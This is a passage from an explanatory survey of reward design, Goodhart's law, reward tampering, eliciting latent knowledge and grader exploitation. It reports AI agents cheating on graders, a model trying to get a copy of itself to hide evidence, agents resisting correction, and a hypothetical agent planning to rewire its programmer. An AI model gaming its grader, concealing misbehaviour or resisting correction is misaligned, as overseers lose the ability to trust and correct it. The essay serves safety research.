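The novelty reward is $0.989\,(1 - 1/c)$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action last taken two steps ago earns about 0.49, and one last taken 100 steps ago earns about 0.98. The agent that eats the most worms gets far more reward for taking an action it hasn't tried recently than for eating.

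### Why the best reward differs from fitness

Singh and colleagues attribute these results to the agents' limitations. With enough time and an adequate model of its surroundings, an agent could learn the fitness-maximising behaviour from the fitness-based reward alone. The agents in the box experiment died before they could learn it, and the foraging agent's model could not represent where the worm was. Potential-based shaping would not have helped the foraging agent, because it preserves the policy that got stuck.

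They quote a similar argument about people by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. If people fully understood cause and effect, they would reproduce most successfully by wanting as many descendants as possible. Because their understanding is incomplete, it helps if they also value intermediate things such as eating and sex.

The best reward function therefore depends on the learner as well as the objective. If the foraging agent could remember which corridors it had checked, it would no longer need a large reward for novelty, and that reward might even distract it from food. A designer who improves a system's abilities may then have to reconsider its reward.

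Basing reward on thirst and closed boxes seems to conflict with the warning against rewarding means as ends, since both matter only as means. Singh and colleagues accept the standard advice that designers should use reward to communicate what they want, not how to achieve it. Their reward functions avoided the usual problem because the search scored each one by the fitness it produced and discarded those that led agents to neglect food. This takes a lot of computation, since testing 54,000 reward functions on 200 layouts each requires more than ten million simulated lifetimes. The search also needs a trustworthy measure of fitness, though only once per lifetime. For the cleaning robot, that measure could be a slow, careful inspection of the whole building.

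### Evaluation functions that evolve

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated agents look for plants, avoid carnivores and can shelter in trees. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network chooses the agent's moves, and the evaluation network scores how good the agent's current situation is. The evaluation network's weights come from the agent's parents and stay fixed for life. A rise in the score makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action, and a fall makes it less likely to. No programmer specifies what the evaluation network should favour, but agents whose networks favour the wrong things tend to die before they reproduce.

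Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than those with only one. They published no code or statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran each type of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps each.

| Neural agents | Average survival of the population, in steps |
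|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but it extended survival by only about 60 steps over learning alone, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. This may be because the runs were short, since selection needs many generations to improve an inherited evaluation. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules helped more, raising survival with learning and evolution to 1,277 steps.

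An evolved evaluation can also decay. Ackley and Littman kept one successful population running far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. Part of the reason was what they called *shielding*. Once agents inherited good behaviour directly, a faulty evaluation network did them less immediate harm, so selection no longer removed the faults. Agents could then learn the wrong behaviour from the faulty network.

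In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit mutated copies of their parents' reward functions, use them to learn, and die of hunger or old age. A positive reward for food evolved from random starting points. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some runs and strongly positive in others, even though a strong reward for movement makes agents waste energy. Selection can therefore leave a population with a reward function that is good enough for survival but not the best available.

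### Learning and steering in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the human brain in similar terms in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026). In his account, the *learning subsystem* includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its outputs are useless at first and improve through experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits specified by the genome and, among other functions, sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. In his simplified example, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms end up with very different aims.

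The steering subsystem can reward only what it can detect. The genome can't attach a reward to the idea of a nutritious meal, because the cortex has to learn that idea, and the genome doesn't specify which neurons will represent it. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs its own senses, tuned to simple cues. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is usually a bird. Sweetness is one such cue for food. When a child first eats cake, the sweet taste produces a reward, and the learning subsystem attaches the reward to its concept of cake. The child can then want cake and plan a trip to the bakery, although no steering circuit can recognise a bakery.

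Byrnes also claims that the brain has no fundamental distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. In his account, the brain credits a reward to whatever the person is thinking about when it arrives. He recalls that taking out his phone at first appealed to him only because he could then check Twitter. After enough repetitions, reaching for the phone became attractive in itself, and he would do it without knowing why.

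The rats that formed a lever-pressing habit fit this account well, but the rats with less training must have kept some record of what the lever was for. Byrnes allows for this in part, because a person can hold a whole plan in mind and value it only for its outcome. He also suggests, as brainstorming, that an AI system could record which innate drive each learned desire came from. This is much like Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent track where its shortcuts came from.

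Experiments directly support some parts of the account. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut the connections between the brainstem and the higher brain in rats. The rats still licked at sugar solution and gaped at bitter quinine, so the brainstem can tell the two apart without the cortex. Vision and smell also reach the brain's innate circuits by different routes from the ones used for learning.

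The clean division into two subsystems is more speculative. Measuring how much of the brain the cortex and neighbouring regions occupy doesn't show that all of that tissue learns from scratch. When asked why he thinks the brain uses reinforcement learning, Byrnes replied that this is controversial and depends on how broadly one defines the term. He also says his ideas about which circuits produce compassion and other social feelings are hypotheses that need much more data.

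### Sweeteners and contraception

A reward based on simple cues should fail when those cues stop predicting what they used to. Artificial sweeteners test this directly. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed in 1950 that hungry rats would learn to run to a goal for a saccharin solution, which contains no usable energy. The taste was rewarding even though the solution did not relieve their hunger.

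However, the body detects sugar in the gut as well as by taste. Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues reported in 2020 that mice offered sugar and a calorie-free sweetener at first drank similar amounts of each, but within two days drank almost only the sugar. Mice that couldn't taste sweetness developed the same preference, because gut cells that detect sugar signal to the brainstem through the vagus nerve. The sweetener triggers the taste response but not this gut signal. It therefore provides a reward without the usual benefit, but that doesn't show a loss of fitness, since the missing calories may do no harm to a person with plenty to eat.

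Sex is rewarding whether or not it leads to pregnancy, and for most of human history people had no reliable way to separate the two. Contraception separates them, and the resulting drop in births can be measured. From 1977, a programme in Matlab, Bangladesh, brought contraceptives and health care door to door in about half of 141 villages. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found in 2007 that by 1982 fertility was about 15% lower in those villages than in the others, and that the gap lasted until 1996. The programme also improved care for mothers and children, so contraceptives may not account for all of the difference.

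In a 2012 study of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson found that people who had fewer children also had fewer descendants in later generations. Children and grandchildren from smaller families did better in education and income, but they did not have enough children to make up for the smaller family size. People in that setting were following their evolved drives and learned aims in ways that lowered their fitness.

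### The dispute over what evolution shows

Several writers take this as a warning about AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that training hard on one exact objective doesn't produce a mind that pursues that objective. His evidence is that selection for reproductive success produced humans, who use birth control. In an essay of the same year, Nate Soares predicts a *sharp left turn*, when an AI system's abilities will at some point extend rapidly to new areas but whatever kept its goals in line with its designers' will not. He points to humans, whose abilities went far beyond those useful to their ancestors while their drives stayed much the same.

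Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the two processes differ too much. Each person's brain learns from the beginning, in the environment where that person grows up. Evolution did not train people in the ancestral world and then release them into the modern one. A hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller are more like two training runs of the same program on different data, so unsurprisingly they want different things.

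Pope also attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to people passing on what they learned. Evolution changes the genome once a generation, while a brain learns throughout life, but for most of prehistory nearly everything an individual learned was lost at death. Once people could pass on enough of their knowledge, it accumulated far faster than genes could change. He argues that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove, because it adjusts the network's parameters directly and keeps the results.

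Pope's first argument makes a convincing case that contraception is a poor example of goal misgeneralisation, because modern people don't carry over goals that an earlier environment trained into them. But they do inherit reward circuits, which still reward sex and sweetness where these no longer bring children or calories. This is a failure of a fixed proxy in a new environment, and an AI developer who reuses an old reward function on new tasks risks the same failure. Developers can at least watch for it and change the reward within days.

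Jacob Cannell went further in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), arguing that humans, with about eight billion alive, are an enormous success by evolution's standard. The population figure is hard to dispute, but it mostly reflects falling death rates and past growth. The data on Swedish families suggest that human drives have since come to match fitness less closely. None of this shows how likely an AI system is to learn to want any particular thing, since evolution is a single case and differs from AI training in many ways.

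### A proposed field of reward function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares the human brain's reward function to the few lines of code that define an AI system's reward. Changing the sign of the reward would turn a program that learns to win a board game into one that learns to lose it. Yet he estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He finds a similar imbalance in neuroscience. He wants researchers to study how human reward circuits lead to compassion, and to look for a reward function that would make a powerful AI system care about people's welfare, though he doesn't claim that one exists.

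To show why this is hard, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, because the program can only penalise the lies it detects, even though the first sounds sensible and the second dangerous.

In a related 2025 essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes asks how closely a system's learned desires should match such a reward. Too much shaping is dangerous because every lie, caught or not, pushes the system closer to wanting to avoid getting caught, which is what the program actually rewards. Developers could stop updating its desires while it still has a general dislike of lying. But a system with too little shaping depends on whatever it happened to learn first, and its dislike of lying may not extend sensibly to new situations, such as a misleading silence.

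Someone who has never taken heroin may want to avoid it for life, although the drug would produce a strong reward. They are better off because their desires don't match their reward circuits. Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates at a fixed time would be too crude, because a system that discovers new things has to learn which of them to want. He sees more promise in blocking particular kinds of update, but has no reliable rule for choosing them.

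Byrnes's proposal is for future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, which he regards as a more likely route to human-level AI than language models. In favor of the brain's design, he notes that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while companies have spent 15 years and billions of dollars teaching cars to do it. One reader replied that a learner driver already has years of experience of the world and uses roads designed for human eyes and habits, so a better reward function explains little of the gap.

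Another reader argued that language models need the same field. Training on text gives them many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning then selects among them. This reader thought that most alignment research examines the few reward schemes already in use, and that few researchers try different ones to compare the results. Singh and colleagues' search method can make such comparisons, but it needs a fitness score for each trained system. A score for how much a system cares about people would have to distinguish real concern from behaviour that only looks like it to the evaluators, and penalising undetected lies is difficult for the same reason.

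## Sensors that are supposed to measure the objective

A sensor responds to a signal that can have causes other than the objective being met. The cleaning robot's camera reads "clean" when its image contains no visible dirt. A clean floor produces such an image, but so does a photograph of a clean floor taped over the lens. The designer can rely on the reading while clean floors are by far its most common cause. Once the robot is rewarded for the reading, it may learn to produce it in other ways.

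### Cleaning the room or covering the camera

Suppose the robot earns 10 for a "clean" reading, loses 5 in time and energy if it cleans the room, and loses 1 if it covers the camera. The software looks for visible dirt, so it also gives a "clean" reading when something covers the lens. The designer values an actually clean room at 10.

| | Cost | Reading | Score from the reading | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
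| Clean the room | 5 | Clean | 5 | 5 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | Clean | 9 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | Dirty | 0 | 0 |

Covering the camera gets the highest score from the camera's reading but the lowest true score, lower even than doing nothing. The designer could put the camera out of reach, but this helps only while covering it lowers the robot's score by more than 5, and a robot that gets better at climbing or handling objects may find an easier way. The proxy fails here because the robot's own action breaks the link between the floor and the reading. A proxy can also fail for statistical reasons while its sensor works perfectly.

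### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and an observed reward $\hat R(s)$. A corruption function $C_s$ turns one into the other:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Where the sensor works, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum of 1 whatever the true reward is. This is worse than noise, which a robot can average out by taking many readings, because the sensor gives the same false reading every time the robot stands in the shower.

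They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for the world it is in. They prove in a "no free lunch" theorem that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror world, every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, and a different corruption function produces exactly the same readings. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both, and over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original world, and let $G$ be what this agent earns there. In the mirror world, the best policy earns $t-m$ and the agent earns $t-G$,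 so its regret is $G-m$. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to

$$(M-G)+(G-m)=M-m$$

At least one of them must be half of $M-m$ or more. Choosing the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem. For the robot, the theorem means that it cannot tell from anything it observes whether the shower's reading is false or the shower's reading is right and all the others are false.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between readings and truth. They therefore assume that some states are safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensor, and that at most $q$ of the other states, which they call "risky," give false readings. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common.

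Even then, an agent can do almost as badly as possible, whether it maximises the readings or uses them only as evidence about the true reward. After visiting every state, the second kind of agent knows all the readings but not which ones are false. It settles in the state that seems, from the readings, to have the highest true reward, but in some world that fits everything it has seen, that state has the lowest. With ten risky states, it can lose an average of 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. This worst-case result doesn't show that such agents usually fail, only that treating the readings as evidence doesn't by itself guarantee good performance.

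### Evidence from other places

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in another state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

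They illustrate the benefit with two states whose true rewards are each 0 or 1, where at most one state gives false readings. An ordinary learner reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1, because either reading might be false. If the agent can instead ask about both states from each one, and gets the answers 0 and 1 both times, those must be the true rewards, because any other pair would require both states to give false answers.

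In general, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of states that can distort its observations. In the second case, most of the observations are always correct. For example, if up to two rooms can distort the robot's readings, it needs evidence about the kitchen from five rooms.

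Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only if no state gives false readings. Learning from people's actions is somewhat better, but those actions mostly provide information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where an agent that learns this way still settles in the wrong state. They see more promise in careful human evaluations in a laboratory, or in stories that describe many situations.

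The theorem assumes that false readings depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This fits a short circuit in a shower, but not a person who wrongly believes that a shiny floor is clean and would give the same wrong answer in all five rooms. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken evaluations need different assumptions. Where better feedback isn't available, they suggest that the agent choose at random among states with high readings instead of going to the highest. With this method, the agent's average loss is at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1% of states give false readings and the other assumptions hold.

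### Changing the program or changing what it sees

The shower robot finds its false reading by accident. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent that plans has a reason to cause a false reading. In their view, the boat that circled to hit the same targets repeatedly was not tampering with its reward, because it didn't interfere with its scoring program.

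They use *causal influence diagrams*, which show the agent's actions, the rewards and everything relevant in between, with arrows for causal influence. The agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. The cleaning robot has two such paths:

- action → floor → camera image → reward
- action → lens → camera image → reward

The designer wants the robot to use only the path through the floor. An arrow shows that an influence is possible but doesn't show whether it is strong or useful, so a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that there is one.

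An agent can tamper with the program that computes the reward or with the information that reaches the program. Everitt and colleagues study tampering with the program in a small grid world with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. The program is corrected if the agent passes the user. Two switches on the floor set whether each rock and each diamond earns +1 or −1.

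| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward the program will give | Sets both switches to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds |
| Judges plans by the present program, and foresees that a new program would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Judges plans by the present program, and plans as if its later actions would also follow that program | Leaves the switches alone, lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |
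| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the right reward | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function, as in Daniel Dewey's design from the first section, lacks the usual reason to flip the switches, because it ignores the rewards that a changed program would give. But if it foresees that a correction would make its later self stop collecting rocks, it has a reason to prevent the correction. The agent in the third row leaves this effect out of its planning, so it neither seeks nor resists the correction.

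This has drawbacks. The third agent may carry rocks to the goal area and then have to carry them out again after the correction. It also has no reason to protect its reward program from accidents. And the result holds only if the reward program affects nothing except the agent's own choices. Otherwise, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them.

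The method also doesn't protect the camera. The robot's current program gives a reward of 10 for a "clean" reading, so a plan to cover the lens still scores 9. Everitt and colleagues note that there is a natural deterrent if the robot also navigates by that camera, because covering it would leave the robot blind. Using a separate camera for the reward would remove this deterrent.

One remedy is a reward function that depends on everything the agent has observed and done, including reaching for the cover. Such a function exists whenever some fixed sequence of responses reliably does the task. However, the simplest such function rewards the agent only for following that sequence exactly, and a designer who knew the sequence could program it directly.

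The other remedy calculates reward from the agent's estimate of the world. A robot with a good predictive model would predict seeing dirt again when the cover came off, so its estimate of the room should still include the dirt. This works only if some later observation could reveal the dirt, because otherwise tracking it wouldn't improve the model's predictions. The reward program also has to interpret the estimate correctly, even though one model might store 90% confidence that the floor is dirty as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9).

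Everitt and colleagues prove these results for idealised agents that pursue exactly the objective they are given, which a trained network may not do. They leave it to others to turn the designs into practical algorithms.

### More cameras, or better questions

Adding cameras can make cleaning more rewarding than tampering, but only if the cameras fail independently. Suppose the robot receives 10 only if every camera reads "clean", and loses 1 for each camera it covers. With $n$ cameras, covering them all yields $10-n$, so cleaning yields more once there are at least six. But if the robot can alter the program that collects the readings, at a total loss of 1, tampering yields 9 however many cameras there are, the same as covering a single camera. A designer may not know every way to make the cameras fail together.

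*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, recommends independent sensors but advises against depending on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor. It also argues that if people have to keep adding sensors to protect something from the system that guards it, they are already in a dangerous position.

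"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search then picks the sequence whose predicted video the second model rates highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false image, while its predicted video still shows the diamond in place.

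To predict that video correctly, the prediction model has to account for the tampering, so that information is somewhere inside the model even though it isn't on the screen. Christiano and colleagues propose training an additional part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the model's internal calculations. People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

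Two different reporters would answer correctly in all the simple cases. A *direct translator* converts what the model represents into terms people use. If the model represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. When tampering fools people, it answers that the diamond is safe. If people made mistakes in the training answers, training would even favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because the human simulator reproduces those mistakes.

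Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or a different reporter. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They therefore reject the simple strategy, even if it would often work in practice.

### Four datasets for detecting tampering

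Two years later, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into a test for language models. Each example in its four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In a *trusted* set, the measurements always agree with the true answer. In an *untrusted* set, some examples are *fake positives*, where every measurement is yes but the true answer is no. The detector has to tell these from real positives without seeing any true answers for the untrusted set.

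| Dataset | What has to be true | Measurements | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "diamond" is still in a list after a short program has run | The vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed description | Four techniques did much better than simple baselines |
| Generated stories | The AI in a story will really make its target profit | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The best technique was far from perfect |
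| Text properties | A text meets a given condition, which triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Two techniques beat the baselines but were well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of its test cases | The simple baselines did best, with a large gap to the ceiling |

A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true answers. In the stories, that model was almost perfect, while some baselines tended to rate the fakes above the real positives. The paper contradicts itself about the diamond dataset. According to the text, none of the techniques came close to the ceiling, but according to a summary table, four did.

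One of the better techniques uses disagreement between sensors. If a vault's contents measure as hard enough to be a diamond but not shiny enough, something has probably interfered with a measurement. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise such examples from the model's internal activity, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. This technique did best on the stories. It also gives a second reason to use several sensors, because examples of failed attempts to fool all of them can help detect successful attempts.

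Roger and colleagues produced the false readings themselves, and no AI system in these experiments was trying to tamper with anything. The models they used had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the text and function datasets, failed tampering left no strong evidence, which they think makes those datasets considerably less realistic. The function dataset was the closest to a problem they expected developers to face soon, except that the model could see the tests.

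Leon Lang's *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is about training from human feedback when people can observe only part of what happened, and David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) discusses difficulties in the Alignment Research Center's later research. AI agents have also begun to exploit the programs that grade them, so researchers now have some real examples to study.

### Graders of AI agents

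A grader is a sensor for whether an agent has done its task. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had trouble deciding what counted as completing a task because the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

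| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheat as a success measures how well the model satisfies the grader, which may reveal little about how well it does the work. Counting every cheat as a failure could underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

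GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR doesn't publish the rate, and it notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The rate also includes only detected cheating, and the check used to detect it is itself a sensor.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to hide it. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A low rate of detected cheating, like a "clean" reading, could therefore mean that there is little cheating or that it is hidden. METR supports OpenAI's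 decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training might teach the model to leave its intentions out. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to understand how a scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This doesn't show what agents learn to want from such experiences, but a designer can't assume that an agent will leave its grader alone just because the task doesn't mention it.

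### Treating the signal as evidence

In all of these cases, the system pursues the signal itself. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed an alternative he called *external reference semantics*. The agent's top-level goal is a hypothesis about something outside the agent, and the hypothesis can be wrong. The thing the goal refers to stays fixed, but the agent can improve its description of it. Programmers' statements are evidence about that thing because the programmers know something about it.

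An agent's certainty about its goals affects how it responds to correction. Suppose an agent has three top-level goals and its programmers want to remove one. If it is certain of all three, it has a reason to resist, because its later self would pursue only two. If it regards them as its best guess, it has a reason to accept, because a correction probably brings the guess closer to the truth.

In Yudkowsky's example, an agent is 90% sure that an action is good, so the action is good in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. In those 90,000, a programmer says the action is good in 72,000, says nothing in 17,991, and mistakenly says it is bad in 9. He assumes that programmers are very likely to object to a bad action. But even if they objected in only half of the 10,000 worlds where the action is bad, an objection would cut the agent's confidence from 90% to 9 in 5,009, or about 0.2%.

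In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the reward function, in a method called *inverse reward design*. The robot treats the function its designer wrote, $\tilde R$, as evidence about the reward the designer really wants, $R^*$. The evidence comes from a particular training environment, $\tilde M$:

$$P(R^* \mid \tilde R, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde R \mid R^*, \tilde M)\,P(R^*)$$

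The first factor on the right is large if maximising $\tilde R$ in the training environment would produce behaviour that is good according to $R^*$. In the main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. Lava never appeared in training, so the written reward is equally compatible with lava being harmless and with it being terrible, and a cautious robot goes around it.

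The cleaning robot can reason in the same way about its lens. Its designer wrote "10 for a clean reading" for a building where nothing ever covered the camera, so the rule fits a designer who wants clean floors and one who wants clean readings. Let $p$ be the probability that the designer wants readings. Cleaning is worth 5 in either case. Covering the camera is worth 9 if the designer wants readings and −1 if not, so on average it is worth

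$$9p-(1-p)=10p-1$$

The robot should therefore cover the camera only if it is more than 60% sure that the designer cares about the reading for its own sake. A robot that judges each plan by its worst case would never cover the camera.

The method depends on a correct account of how the designer's words or rules relate to what the designer wants. The robot never observes the true reward, so it can't learn this account from data alone, and, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the designer has to supply it. A common account assumes that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this doesn't describe feedback that the robot has tampered with. Yudkowsky warns that if the designer gets the details wrong, the goals will become "mere proxies" for whatever signals can adjust them. In an imagined dialogue he wrote, an agent decides that its real goal must be its programmer's satisfaction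 with its goal system, and plans to rewire the programmer's brain.

Even a well-designed agent of this kind has a reason to seek more evidence, and it could cause harm by forcefully interrogating people to get it. The agent could instead estimate what instructions people would have given if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, so that it gains nothing by manipulating the instructions they actually give. But then it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under that policy. An agent that treats feedback as evidence can also dismiss a real correction as uninformative if it has the wrong model of its designer.

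## What happens when a proxy is optimised harder

Suppose nothing interferes with the cleaning robot's camera, which gives each room a score, and cleaner rooms usually get higher scores. An engineer tests ten cleaning routines and keeps the one with the highest score, and the building gets cleaner. Testing 1,000 routines, training the robot for longer or giving it a larger network would each put more *optimisation pressure* on the score. Past some point, the building may get dirtier while the score keeps rising.

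This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The usual wording today is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How much harm the extra optimisation does depends on the kind of error in the proxy.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a score and a goal come apart:

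| Form | What goes wrong | In the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error | The best of 1,000 routines was partly lucky with the light |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme scores | Shinier floors are usually cleaner, but the shiniest have a thick layer of wax |
| Causal | Acting on the score, or on something that only accompanies the goal, leaves the goal unchanged | Well-kept rooms tend to have open blinds, so the robot opens the blinds |
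| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the score | The robot earns reward for each patch it cleans, so it tips out its dust bin and cleans up again |

The extremal form can arise because a designer fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a relationship that curves at more extreme values. It can also arise because the relationship itself changes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for, so its highest readings no longer predict damage in the same way.

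In the causal form, the designer's action can break a relationship the designer understood correctly. A company that places windmills according to past wind speeds changes the wind by building them. Covering a camera lens is an extreme case because it sets the score without changing the floor.

The dust-bin trick resembles the story that gave the "cobra effect" its name. In that story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the payment.

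A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because with regressional error alone, optimising the proxy harder makes the score more misleading but still improves the result.

### Choosing by a noisy score

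Let $V$ be the true worth of a cleaning routine and $X$ the error in its score, so that the engineer sees only $U = V + X$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two then play identical roles in the sum, so given a score of $u$ they have the same expected size. Since they add up to $u$,

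$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The best of ten routines scores about 2.2 on average and is worth about 1.1. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Picking from 1,000 routines instead of ten roughly doubles both the true worth and the amount by which the score overstates it.

Demski and Garrabrant call this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. If every score has the same error variance, the correction halves them all and the engineer picks the same routine as before. The correction matters more when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 predicts a worth of 2, but a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 predicts a worth of 2.4, so the engineer should choose the routine with the lower score.

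The picture changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but produces occasional huge values. Calculating the expected worth directly gives:

| Score | Expected worth with normal error | Expected worth with heavy-tailed error |
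|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

A score of 100 almost certainly comes from one very large error, because a routine worth close to 100 is far less likely. The engineer therefore learns almost nothing about worth from the score, and the routine's expected worth falls back to the average of 0.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general for a slightly stronger kind of heavy tail, if worth and error are independent and worth has a sufficiently lighter tail than error. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and worth has no upper limit, expected worth grows without limit as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same sum of worth and error, and finds that score and worth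 are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than worth has. In the table, this happens above a score of about 3.

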